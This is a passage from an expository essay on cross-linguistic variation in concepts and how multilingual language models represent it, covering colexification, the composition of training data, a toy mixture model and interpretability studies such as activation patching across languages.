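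The average similarity between families was 0.09 for emotion concepts and 0.35 for colour concepts. Networks with few links can produce artificially low values, so Jackson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only clusters that matched better than chance. The difference narrowed but remained, with averages of 0.22 for emotion and 0.41 for colour. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages. Some Austronesian languages have one word for pity and love. Families that were closer geographically had more similar clusters.

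Despite this variation, Jackson and colleagues found a common structure. They asked 200 people online to rate the emotions on six dimensions, and tested which ratings best predicted the clusters. Valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 language families they could analyse. Activation, or how much bodily arousal an emotion involves, was the best predictor in the other six. Dominance, certainty, sociality and the tendency to approach or avoid something were much weaker predictors. Languages therefore rarely group pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones, although some group love with pity. They differ considerably in how they group the unpleasant emotions.

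Colexification works for thousands of languages and needs no large collection of text. Its main weakness is that people can use one word for two things and still distinguish them, as Koreans do with *halmeoni*. Dictionaries may also list senses that hardly anyone uses. Thompson and colleagues found that their own measure explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in the Dutch–English ratings as one based on colexification. Their test covered general vocabulary, though, so it does not show how well colexification works for emotions.

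The choice of method has also led researchers to different conclusions about words for the physical world. Youn and colleagues studied colexification in 81 languages and found that words such as "sun", "water" and "mountain" had a universal structure. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) later used embeddings to examine the same 22 concepts and found moderate variation, with nearby languages more alike for 20 of them.

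### Concrete and abstract words

Studies disagree on whether concrete words, such as "feather", match their translations more closely in meaning than abstract words, such as "justice". Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how concrete a word is and how closely its translations match, and Karidi and colleagues found none for individual words either. But Lewis and colleagues divided words into ten groups from most abstract to most concrete, and found that the more concrete groups matched better across 35 languages.

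They attribute the conflict to method. Thompson's study took about a thousand words from chosen domains and compared each with its hundred nearest neighbours. Lewis and colleagues started from 10,000 words and compared words however far apart they were. This could well change the results. Speakers of most languages probably agree that a dog has more to do with a cat than with a trumpet, and concrete words may match well on easy comparisons like this. Concreteness may not help with harder ones, such as whether a dog has more to do with a wolf or a sheep. Lewis and colleagues say that repeating Thompson's analysis gave a small effect of concreteness, which grew as they added words and comparisons. Confusingly, they describe it as a negative relationship with alignment, which taken literally would mean that concrete words match worse.

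The correlation of 0.82 between concreteness and alignment in the Wikipedia data may overstate how strongly the two are related for individual words. It was calculated from the averages of ten groups of words, which leaves out the variation within each group, and averaging can make a weak tendency look very strong.

Machine translation is another possible source of error. Lewis and colleagues used Google Translate to match words between the Wikipedias, and abstract words are probably harder to translate correctly out of context. But they found a similar correlation, 0.78, in 38,500 TOEFL exam essays written in English by learners from the same 35 language backgrounds, so translation could not have caused the result. Essays by people with the same native language also resembled each other more than they resembled other people's, which Lewis and colleagues call a semantic accent. This effect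 was stronger among essays with low scores.

Their most useful finding for comparing ontologies may be that languages tend to form similar clusters of words, such as foods, body parts or spiritual beings, but differ much more in how close one cluster is to another. Two communities could therefore have nearly the same concepts of food and of religion, but very different ideas of how closely the two are related. A study that examines one domain at a time, as most work on colour and kinship does, would miss this difference.

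### Measuring languages with multilingual models

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, nearly twice as many as in Thompson's study. They gave each word by itself to two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large, and recorded the word's final hidden state. For each language they calculated the distance between every pair of concepts and checked whether the distances were in the same order in other languages.

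The researchers found better agreement between languages for concepts they call "socio-cultural" than for those they call "nature and motion". In mBERT, the average rank correlations between languages were about 0.13 for socio-cultural concepts and 0.08 for nature and motion. In XLM-R-large, they were about 0.08 and 0.02. The difference persisted when the researchers reclassified some concepts. All the correlations are very low, although they were higher than those from every one of 2,000 random shufflings of the concepts.

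This study's "socio-cultural" group includes words of evaluation, but also numerals, colours, time, physical properties, everyday actions and manufactured objects, so the label is misleading for anyone interested in morality. Thompson's results suggest that numerals and time would show high agreement even if the other words did not. This study therefore does not show that people around the world agree more about social and moral concepts than about nature.

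A more basic problem is that mBERT and XLM-R-large each learned roughly a hundred languages at once. Thompson's embeddings kept the languages apart, but these models could have represented the Korean and English words for a concept more similarly than speakers of the two languages use them. Wang and colleagues would then have measured a blend of languages and attributed it to the individual languages. Overall agreement is so low that blending can't have erased the differences, and feeding in words without context probably added a lot of noise. But the models could have blended the languages more in some domains than in others, which would distort the study's comparison between domains.

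Spelling may also have affected the results. Wang and colleagues found that more distantly related languages differed more in every group of concepts, but they estimated relatedness from the forms of words. Dutch and Afrikaans share many spellings, and a multilingual model splits identically spelled words into the same tokens, so it would represent them alike even if speakers used them somewhat differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the models' training limit their conclusions and that the results still need to be compared with speakers' own judgements.

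### Listening to the same story

Brain imaging supports a more universalist view. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) analysed brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. The researchers ran each version of the story through a model trained only on that language. For each listener, they fitted a formula that predicted activity at each point in the brain from the model's hidden states.

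The researchers tested each formula on a part of the story not used to fit it. A formula fitted to an English speaker also predicted the average brain activity of Chinese and French listeners at the same points in the story. It worked in largely the same brain regions as it did for other English speakers, and only slightly less well. The drop in accuracy was clearest in areas that process the sound of speech. They conclude that speakers of different languages partly share their representations of meaning.

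This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of linguistic relativity, but it is compatible with Thompson's results, because a story supplies context that a single word lacks. When the narrator meets a small boy who asks for a drawing of a sheep, listeners in all three languages can follow the same events even if their words for "small" have different neighbours. Their brain activity could match because they are following the same plot, which would reveal little about where each of them places the boundaries between concepts.

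The material also favoured agreement between languages. Zada and colleagues note that they used a single book for young readers, in professional translations meant to preserve its meaning, and that the match was still "far from perfect". They also say that they concentrated on what the languages have in common. Finding that representations are partly shared does not rule out substantial differences between them.

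### The concepts that vary most

In Thompson and colleagues' data, numerals and question words align best, and verbs, prepositions and conjunctions align worst. Karidi and colleagues also put motion and basic actions near the bottom. The evidence on nature is less clear. Wang and colleagues found low agreement for "nature and motion", but this may come mostly from motion, since Thompson and colleagues rank animals and the physical world in the top third of their domains. Emotion concepts vary more than colour concepts in the colexification data, and "emotions and values" ranks seventh from the bottom of Thompson's 21 domains.

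*Language Unalignability* (2026) offers a theory of why some concepts match worse than others. It argues that uncertainty in translation is concentrated in identifiable kinds of concepts rather than present everywhere. Honorifics are one example, because their meaning depends on who is speaking to whom and many languages have few equivalents. Another is the Chinese term *qing*, whose meaning has shifted over roughly two thousand years. The paper defines two concepts as unalignable when no mapping between them can keep two measures of distortion within set limits. This definition depends on the model used to represent the concepts, so a pair that is unalignable with one model could be alignable with another.

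The word-list studies also leave out many of the most difficult cases. Thompson and colleagues deliberately chose highly translatable words and excluded any concept that was missing from more than half of their languages, so a concept that only one community names could not appear in their results.

Very little of this evidence concerns value words. "Emotions and values" is a single domain, so its average doesn't show how value words score on their own. Jackson's networks include "bad" and "proud", but they were designed to study feelings. Lewis and colleagues mention injustice and democracy as examples of abstract concepts but don't report how well either one matches. No study here gives separate results for value words such as "fairness", "duty", "honour" and "harm". These words are abstract, and no external system like a calendar fixes how they relate to each other, so their meanings may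 well vary at least as much as those of emotion words. That is a guess from neighbouring domains, and the weak link that Thompson and colleagues found between culture and emotion words is a reason for caution.

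## Whose text models learn from, and what training does with a mixture

A model can learn a community's concepts only from the text in its training data, and some communities have put far more text online than others. Most widely used language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that the main language was English for 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish for 1.3%, Persian for 0.7% and Arabic for 0.65%.

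### Languages on the web and in training mixtures

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table shows the first share divided by the second.

| Language | Pages (%) | Speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
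| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

German and Japanese have more pages per speaker than English, but only because the speaker counts include everyone who speaks English as a second language. *List of languages by total number of speakers* reproduces Ethnologue's 2026 figures, which put English at 1,493 million speakers, of whom only 372 million, or about 4.5% of the world's population, are native.

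These page counts are rough. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 36% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text in the August 2026 crawl were only in English, and that another 25% combined English with another language. English's share could therefore be from 36% to 61%, depending on how one counts the mixed pages. Common Crawl also probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya (*M-GATE*, 2026).

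Developers partly choose whose text a model learns from, because they don't have to copy the web's proportions. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixture behind EuroLLM, a model intended mainly for European languages. English made up 50% of the data for the first nine-tenths of training and 32.5% for the last tenth. Spanish and French had about 6% each, Chinese 3–4%, Russian and Polish 2–3%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%. Estonian has about a million speakers, so its share of the data is many times their share of the world's population, while the share for Chinese is far below that of its speakers.

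About 40% of the training data for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, is in languages other than English. Much of that comes from FineWeb-2, a filtered collection of non-English web pages. According to the figures in *Apertus* (2025), six languages (Russian, Mandarin, German, Spanish, Japanese and French) account for 60% of FineWeb-2's documents. French and Standard Arabic each have about 334 million speakers, according to the Ethnologue totals in Fomin's *The Most Spoken Languages in the World in 2026*, but FineWeb-2 has nearly six times as many documents in French as in Standard Arabic.

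Developers of the best-known open models disclose less. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts multilingual text at about 8% of the training tokens and divides the rest among general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and code. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36 trillion training tokens in 119 languages and dialects but doesn't give each language's share. Researchers studying whether Qwen's concepts follow its majority language therefore can't look up how much of the training text was in that language.

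### Filters, translations and tokenizers

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect, and their filters affect whose writing remains. For 20 languages with plenty of text in FineWeb-2, including Russian and Turkish, the Apertus developers kept only the 10% or 33% of documents that scored highest for quality. They sampled the other languages at random, so only the text in those 20 languages was skewed towards what the quality filter scores highly.

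Quality filters respond to style as well as substance. Common Crawl describes a test of a widely used filter for educational text. Reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia changed the filter's decision on about 7% of them. The effect is modest, but it suggests that a community that explains things in stories or forum arguments could lose more of its text than one that writes encyclopedia entries.

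Translated text gives small languages more data, though some of it may reflect the categories of the original language. In the first phase of EuroLLM's training, most of the parallel data (the same text in two languages) paired another language with English. An English translator renders both Korean *hyeong* and *oppa* as "brother", and Indonesian *kakak* as either "brother" or "sister". A model that learned these sibling words from such pairs would have little direct evidence that both languages distinguish older from younger siblings. The final tenth of EuroLLM's training added texts in several languages at once, which might supply some of that evidence.

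Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited, after correcting for detection errors. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. If developers could remove all of these pages, English-only pages would fall to about 24% of the original total and pages with no English to about 31%, which would reduce English's advantage. Leaving them in adds English text, and even a page that a model writes in Turkish could pass on concepts the model learned mostly from English.

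Some developers also generate training text on purpose. Wilson and colleagues note that about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. The generating models' categories would be well represented in such data, whoever wrote the original text.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, adds a less visible imbalance. Developers usually build one by finding the character sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so a common English word tends to become one token while a word in a rarer language becomes several. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English for the same text, 3% of the training tokens in that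 language contain about as much content as 1% in English. A language's share of the tokens can therefore overstate how much a model could learn from it.

### Why a language is not a community

A mixture balanced across languages could still represent some speakers of a language better than others. Mortazavi and colleagues deal mainly with standard Iranian Persian and treat Dari and Tajik as separate varieties because their vocabulary and social setting differ, as does Tajik's script. A model that learned kinship or politeness terms from Iranian websites would not necessarily have learned how people in Kabul or Dushanbe use them.

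Governments also write a noticeable share of the web text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) calculates that state media supply 5.3% of the Arabic pages in FineWeb-2 and 3.4% of the Turkish ones. In several languages with little text online, the outlets of one or a few states supply 5% to 18%. Russian and Chinese state media also publish a great deal, but there are so many other pages in those languages that their shares are only 1.0% and 0.2%. When a model learns a concept such as "terrorism" or "the nation" from a language with little text online, a government may influence that concept more than most of the language's speakers do.

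About three-quarters of English speakers learned another language first, and a model can't always distinguish an English page written in Manila from one written in Manchester. Some of what looks like "the English ontology" in the training data may therefore already be an average over many communities.

### How Wikipedia's language editions differ

Wikipedia can show how differently text in different languages treats the same concept, because volunteers write its language editions largely independently. Developers also value it as training data. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, compared articles on 150 concepts in 20 editions. The study used 30 concepts from each of four domains (religion, politics, popular culture, and science and technology) and 30 neutral ones, such as chemical elements, small numbers and common animals. Of the 3,000 possible articles, 2,799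 existed and were long enough to use.

Chen took the opening section of each article and used a multilingual model called LaBSE to turn it into an embedding. The distance between two versions is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. These raw distances are misleading, because LaBSE matches some pairs of languages better than others. For the neutral concepts, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian but 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. A distance of 0.3 would be large for the first pair and small for the second. Chen therefore subtracted a baseline:

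calibrated distance = distance for the concept − average distance for neutral concepts in the same two languages

A positive result means two editions differ more about the concept than about things like iron and dogs. Chen repeated the analysis with two other models, MPNet and CMLM, to check whether the results depended on LaBSE.

| Domain | LaBSE | MPNet | CMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +0.034 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
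| Politics | +0.005 | −0.026 | −0.042 |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | −0.019 | −0.041 |
| Science and technology | −0.024 | −0.032 | −0.063 |

With all three models, editions differed most about religion and least about science and technology. Science was reliably below the neutral baseline with every model, but religion was significantly above it only with LaBSE, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the claim that editions differ more about religion than about neutral things.

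Scores vary widely between concepts in the same domain, which the domain averages don't show. In politics, "censorship" scored +0.108 and "refugee" +0.057, while "democracy" scored −0.068, about the same as "DNA". "Sacrifice" had the highest score of all, at +0.115, followed among religious concepts by "clergy" and "martyr". The close agreement between editions about democracy is perhaps surprising, given how much people disagree about it. Encyclopedists may share a textbook definition, which needn't match how their readers use the word.

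The study measures framing, or how editors describe a concept. Differences in framing could reflect any of the differences in structure, knowledge or values distinguished earlier. An article on temples might focus on Buddhist buildings in one edition and Greek ruins in another, even if the editors of both would agree on which buildings are temples. Chen says the distance cannot distinguish disagreement about a concept's meaning from emphasis on different aspects of it. He did not compare the distances with human judgements.

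Wikipedia's language editions also don't represent nations or cultures. The Chinese government has blocked Wikipedia, so the Chinese edition's editors are mostly in Taiwan, Hong Kong and overseas. In the Swahili edition, Chen flagged 44 of the 106 usable articles as likely products of bots or a translation tool. Excluding the flagged articles in all editions hardly changed the results. Still, the text a model trained on Swahili Wikipedia learns from is often not a Swahili speaker's own account of the concept.

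### Averages, mixtures and majorities

Suppose two communities distinguish cups from mugs by height, on a scale from 0 (shortest) to 1 (tallest). Community A calls any drinking vessel above 0.2 a mug, while community B uses the word only above 0.8. A supplies 90% of the training text and B supplies 10%.

If a model has to use a single boundary *x* for everyone, and its error is the squared distance from each writer's own boundary, the average error is:

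E(x) = 0.9(x − 0.2)² + 0.1(x − 0.8)²

The error is smallest at the weighted average, x = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, where it is 0.0324. Using A's boundary for both communities gives an error of 0.036, so the average reduces the error by only 10%. A model that can tell the communities apart can use 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, which leaves no error.

Almost all the error at 0.26 is on B's text. The squared error is 0.0036 for A's text and 0.2916 for B's, 81 times as large. If B is half the population, an average by people would put the boundary at 0.5, equally far from both. But the error on the training text at 0.5 is 0.09, nearly three times the minimum. Training would reach 0.5 only if the developers made each of B's texts count nine times as much as each of A's.

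Language models, though, are trained to predict words and are never given a boundary as a target. When a writer mentions a vessel of height 0.5, the next word has a 90% chance of being "mug" and a 10% chance of being "cup". A model that can't tell who is writing predicts best by giving the words exactly those probabilities, which are a mixture of the two systems rather than an average.

| Height | A says | B says | Averaged boundary (0.26) | Mixed probabilities | Likeliest word |
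|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | cup | cup | cup | 100% cup | cup |
| 0.23 | mug | cup | cup | 90% mug | mug |
| 0.50 | mug | cup | mug | 90% mug | mug |
| 0.90 | mug | mug | mug | 100% mug | mug |

Averaging the boundary makes the vessel at 0.23 a cup, although "mug" would be the word for it in nine-tenths of the text. Mixing the probabilities keeps both usages in their original proportions. Always choosing the most likely word reproduces A's system exactly.

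The three also respond differently to changes in the amount of text. If B's share rises from 10% to 40%, the averaged boundary moves smoothly from 0.26 to 0.44, and the probability of "cup" for a vessel at 0.5 rises from 10% to 40%. The most likely word stays "mug" until B supplies more than half of the text, then switches abruptly to "cup".

How strongly the majority dominates also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how the software picks a word from the model's probabilities. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, "mug" keeps its 90%. At 0.5 its probability becomes:

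0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99

As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks "mug". At a temperature of 2, "mug" falls to 75%. The model's internal numbers are the same in every case. So a user who asks a hundred times and sees only "mug" can't tell whether the model has lost B's usage or the software never selects it. Post-training can also shift the probabilities, which makes a majority answer from a finished chatbot even harder to trace to the training text.

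The example is much simpler than any real concept. It has one dimension and two communities whose members agree perfectly among themselves, whereas in the colour-naming data, speakers of the same language disagreed near every boundary. Influence may not be proportional to text volume, since developers repeat some documents and a model may learn little from the thousandth near-identical page. Concepts also depend on each other, so moving the boundary of "mug" changes what is left for "cup", "glass" and "jar". Sibling terms, unlike "cup" and "mug", don't divide a scale, so they have no boundary to average.

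### Why a model might keep several systems, or merge them

The model in the example has no error once it knows who is writing, so training favors using clues about the writer. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas develops this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). The people who wrote the training text have contradictory beliefs and different aims, so no single set of beliefs would predict all of it well. A model can do better by inferring what a passage's writer believes and wants, and continuing the passage to match. Andreas claims only that current models sometimes do this, and that the representations they form are partial and approximate. His argument is about beliefs and intentions, but it applies equally to where a writer puts the boundary between cups and mugs.

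The clues need not be conclusive. Suppose that half of B's texts mention a certain festival, and that only 5% of A's do. Before reading anything, the model should give a 10% chance that a text comes from B. After the festival appears, Bayes' rule gives:

P(B | festival) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

"Cup" is now slightly more likely than "mug" for a vessel of height 0.5, so even software that always picks the most likely word will give B's answer. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the chance of "cup" to about 92%. With good enough clues, a model can use a community's own concept every time, even if that community supplies only a tenth of the text.

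Language is usually the most obvious clue. Chen cites an experiment in which the same model credited the invention of radio to Popov when asked in Russian, and to Marconi when asked in English or Italian. This is a difference in knowledge, but Andreas's argument predicts this kind of switching. Language doesn't help the model identify people who share a language with a larger community. If members of B ask a question in A's language without mentioning anything distinctive, the model will probably answer as A would.

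Keeping systems apart also uses some of the model's capacity, which is limited because the model has a fixed number of adjustable values for everything it learns. The benefit of a separate system depends on how much error it removes. Training measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct word. Not knowing who is writing adds an average of 0.47 bits of error each time someone names a vessel of medium height. If B supplies only 1% of the text, this falls to 0.08 bits. The model therefore gains less from learning a smaller community's system and is more likely to use the capacity for something else. The same is true of concepts that people seldom write about.

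Merging also has benefits. Where two languages agree about a concept, a shared representation lets the model apply what it learned from a billion English pages to a language with very few. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, found that adding languages to a model of fixed size at first improved its results for languages with little text. Beyond a certain number, overall performance declined, though a larger model reduced the problem. Today's models are far larger, so capacity is probably less of a constraint for common concepts. But a larger model still has only the few pages that B's members have written. If those pages rarely mention a vessel between 0.2 and 0.8, the model has almost no evidence that B's members would call it a cup.

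## How models come to share concepts across languages

Training can reward a model both for merging two languages' concepts and for keeping them apart. Researchers have examined the hidden states of multilingual models to see which happens, and in most of the models they examined, it depends on the layer.

Körner and colleagues summarise a three-stage account that several research groups have proposed. Early layers convert text in the input language into a representation of its meaning. Middle layers process that representation in much the same way whatever the language. Late layers turn the result into words of the output language. On this account, if someone asks a model in French for the opposite of *petit*, the early layers convert the French words into representations of smallness and opposites, the middle layers derive largeness from these, and the late layers produce *grand*. If someone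 asked in Chinese, the first and last stages would differ, but the middle one would be largely the same.

### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, call the shared middle stage a semantic hub. They took the term from a theory in neuroscience that a hub in the brain's temporal lobe combines information from sight, hearing and the other senses. They hypothesize that a model gives inputs with the same meaning similar hidden states, even if the inputs are in different languages.

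The similarity between two long lists of numbers is hard to interpret by itself, so Wu and colleagues tested a comparison:

sim(sentence, its translation) > sim(sentence, unrelated sentence in the other language)

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the last token of each sentence. The study used 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences from professional translators. At each layer, it subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other, because a model's hidden states can be somewhat similar for all sentences.

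Llama 2 and Llama 3 learned mostly from English, Baichuan 2 mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM from a fairly balanced mixture of languages. In all four models, representations of translations resembled each other more than those of unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. BLOOM is the most informative case because it shows that a model can have a shared space without one language dominating its training.

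A similar pattern appears with arithmetic, images and sound. A model's hidden states for "5+3" are closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for a sum with a different value, although the two expressions share no symbols. In models that also process images or sound, the hidden states for a picture and its caption, or a noise and its label, are more similar than those for mismatched pairs.

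Wu and colleagues tested whether similar hidden states across languages affect what a model writes or are only a by-product of training. They made a steering vector from the difference between Llama 3's hidden states for the English words "Good" and "Bad" at a middle layer, then added a multiple of it at the same layer while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive or more negative, depending on the vector's direction. Vectors made from English words worked about as well as vectors made from *Bueno* and *Malo* or their Chinese equivalents, usually with little loss of fluency or relevance.

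This is good evidence that the model uses the shared space, but "good" and "bad" are among the easiest concepts to test. Jackson and colleagues found that pleasantness shapes the emotion vocabulary of most language families, so a model would need a direction for it in almost any language. A vector for pity would be a harder test, because some Austronesian languages group pity with love.

Researchers also used arithmetic to test how the later layers use the shared representation. When a model was about to complete "4=1+" with 3, they added a vector derived from English number words that pushed the answer from three towards two. At the most effective strength, the model wrote "2" and then "+1" in over 90% of cases, making the equation true again. If the vector had only swapped one symbol for another at the end, the model would not be expected to correct the sum.

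### Moving a concept between translations

Steering with "Good" and "Bad" changes the general tone of a text. Activation patching can test a particular concept, such as a mill.

Körner and colleagues illustrate the method by giving a model five translations from Estonian to French, followed by the Estonian word *seelik* ("skirt"). Normally the model would write the French word for "skirt". To change this, the researchers first run the model on two other prompts that ask for translations of "mill", one from Spanish to English and the other from Polish to Russian. In each run, they save the hidden states at the last token of the word for "mill", from a middle layer onward, then average them across the two runs, layer by layer. They then run the skirt prompt again, replacing the hidden states at the last token of *seelik* with these averages. The model writes *moulin*, the French word for "mill".

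The "mill" prompts contained no French or Estonian. If the hidden states for "mill" were entirely different in each language, their average would probably be meaningless to the model and unlikely to produce the right word in yet another language. The model still answers in French because the patch doesn't change the rest of the prompt, including the five examples.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, starting with a simpler experiment. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, one prompt asking it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another asking it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the same position in the second, one layer at a time. The table shows which word the model then favoured, averaged over 200 such pairs of prompts.

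| Layer patched | Word the model favoured |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | Chinese word for "lemon" |
| 12–16 | *limone* (Italian for "lemon") |
| 17–31 | *libro* (Italian for "book") |

Patching the copied state into the first twelve layers makes little difference, because later layers can still get both the language and the concept from the rest of the prompt. From layer 12 to layer 16, the copied state specifies Italian but not yet a book, so the model combines Italian with the lemon from its own prompt and outputs *limone*. After layer 16, the copied state specifies both Italian and the book. *Limone* is not the answer to either prompt, so the model must represent the output language and the concept separately enough for one to change without the other.

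That leaves open whether the concept is independent of language. The model might first select Italian as the output language, then represent "book" in a specifically German way, and finally apply something like a German–Italian dictionary. Dumas and colleagues reasoned that if so, averaging a concept's hidden states over several languages would produce an incoherent mixture. Instead, patching in the average improved Llama 2's translations. With another patching set-up, a model could write a definition of the averaged concept. They report similar results in six other models, including Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23, which are not mainly English projects.

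Averaging has a drawback for anyone interested in how concepts differ. Dumas and colleagues consider the possibility that a hidden state is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. A more cautious version adds a third part, *d*, for anything peculiar to that concept in that language:

h(mill, Spanish) = c(mill) + l(Spanish) + d(mill, Spanish)

Averaging over languages preserves *c*, which is the same in all of them, and shrinks the *d* parts if they point in unrelated directions. The average of seven such *d* parts would be only about 38% (1/√7) as long as a typical one. A successful patch therefore shows that *c* exists and that the model can use it, but not that *d* is small. For a word like *oppa*, *d* might encode that the brother is older and that his sibling is female.

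### When the shared space appears

A model might begin with a separate set of concepts for each language and merge them later. To test this, Körner and colleagues applied the averaging test to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They used 256 pairs of concepts, more than any earlier study of this kind. The averages left out English and both languages of the translation being tested. The average for French to English combined 42 other language pairs, such as Finnish to Polish. The model had to produce words in English, Russian or Chinese. The researchers counted a translation as correct only if the whole word was right, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token.

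For most language pairs, patched translations were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or more accurate, throughout training. The first checkpoint came after roughly 48 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens, or about 1%. Ordinary translation was easy to match at the first two checkpoints, because many of the model's outputs were gibberish and it often copied words without translating them. But the shared space was clearly in place long before training ended.

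To test whether English concepts came first, the researchers also patched in hidden states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. Early in training, these worked better than the averages from other languages when the output was English, but not by much. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the averages worked as well or better. This makes a long English-only phase unlikely, though the model could still have merged separate systems before the first checkpoint.

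Languages with a larger share of the training data connect better to the shared space. Ordinary translation was more accurate for these languages, and mostly failed for Welsh and Swahili, which EuroLLM's developers did not include in the training data. They also left out Cantonese, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin. Patching reduced the effect of the input language, as the three-stage account predicts, because the patch supplies a concept that the early layers would otherwise have to extract from the text. The output language still mattered. Patching helped most when the model wrote English, less when it wrote Chinese, and least when it wrote Russian, which matches the order of their shares of the training data.

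Translation improved in the last tenth of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest that it improved because the developers added parallel texts in several languages at that stage. They may be right, but the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% then, and no experiment tested the two changes separately.

Patched translations into English were more often wrong for infrequent words, and for French and Spanish input, patching made translations of the rarest words less accurate. The shared space seems least reliable for concepts people seldom write about, which would include many that matter mainly to small communities.

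Native speakers classified the wrong answers and judged more of them partly right than completely wrong. Some were related words, such as "dress" for "skirt", and some were more general, such as "drink" for "liquor". Overly general words were more common than overly specific ones. If kinship terms behave the same way, a model with an imprecise representation of *hyeong* would tend to produce "brother". Nobody has shown this for kinship terms, but one would expect it if the model kept the general category and lost the finer one.

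### Better translations or different senses

Körner and colleagues also found that patching sometimes appeared to improve translation ability only because it changed which sense of an ambiguous word the model chose, or stopped the model from copying a word that looked like English.

| Input | Ordinary output | Patched output |
|---|---|---|
| *avocat* (French) | avocado | attorney |
| *mañana* (Spanish) | morning | tomorrow |
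| *tour* (French) | tour | tower |

French speakers use *avocat* for both a lawyer and an avocado. Most other languages have separate words for the two, so averaging the hidden states for "attorney" over those languages removes the avocado meaning. The score then improves because the word list happened to have "attorney" as the correct answer. For *mañana*, both answers are correct Spanish, and the patch only changed which one the model gave. Some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found could have the same cause. They accepted synonyms as correct, but a list of synonyms for "attorney" would not include "avocado".

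Averaging can remove the link between lawyers and avocados without harming anyone's understanding of lawyers. But it would also weaken the connection between grief and regret that Persian speakers express with *ænduh*, which may reflect how they understand grief. Researchers did the averaging in these experiments, so the results don't show that a model averages concepts on its own. They do show that averaging keeps the sense most languages share and tends to remove connections found in only one language.

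To check that EuroLLM was not unusual, the researchers repeated part of the study with two larger models. Apertus 8B already had a shared space at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo 2 7B also had one, even though its developers trained it on an English collection that contained other languages only by accident. In OLMo 2, averages over other languages worked less well than patches from English, but they improved as training went on. Even a little text in other languages seems to be enough to start a shared space, but more seems to be needed to connect those languages to it properly.

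### Multilingual features

A hidden state contains many pieces of information, so two states can be similar overall for reasons that have little to do with the concept being studied. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these pieces in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that approximates part of a model's computation using thousands of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. One feature might be active only on text about sport, and another only on Arabic text. Researchers can map the circuit behind a particular answer by tracing how features affect each other and the next word.

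Harrasse and colleagues measured how multilingual each feature was with entropy, which is high when something is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. For five languages, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

H(f) = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

Here pₗ is the share of text sequences activating feature *f* that are in language *l*. A feature active only in French scores 0, and one equally common in all five languages scores 1. A feature split evenly between English and German scores about 0.43.

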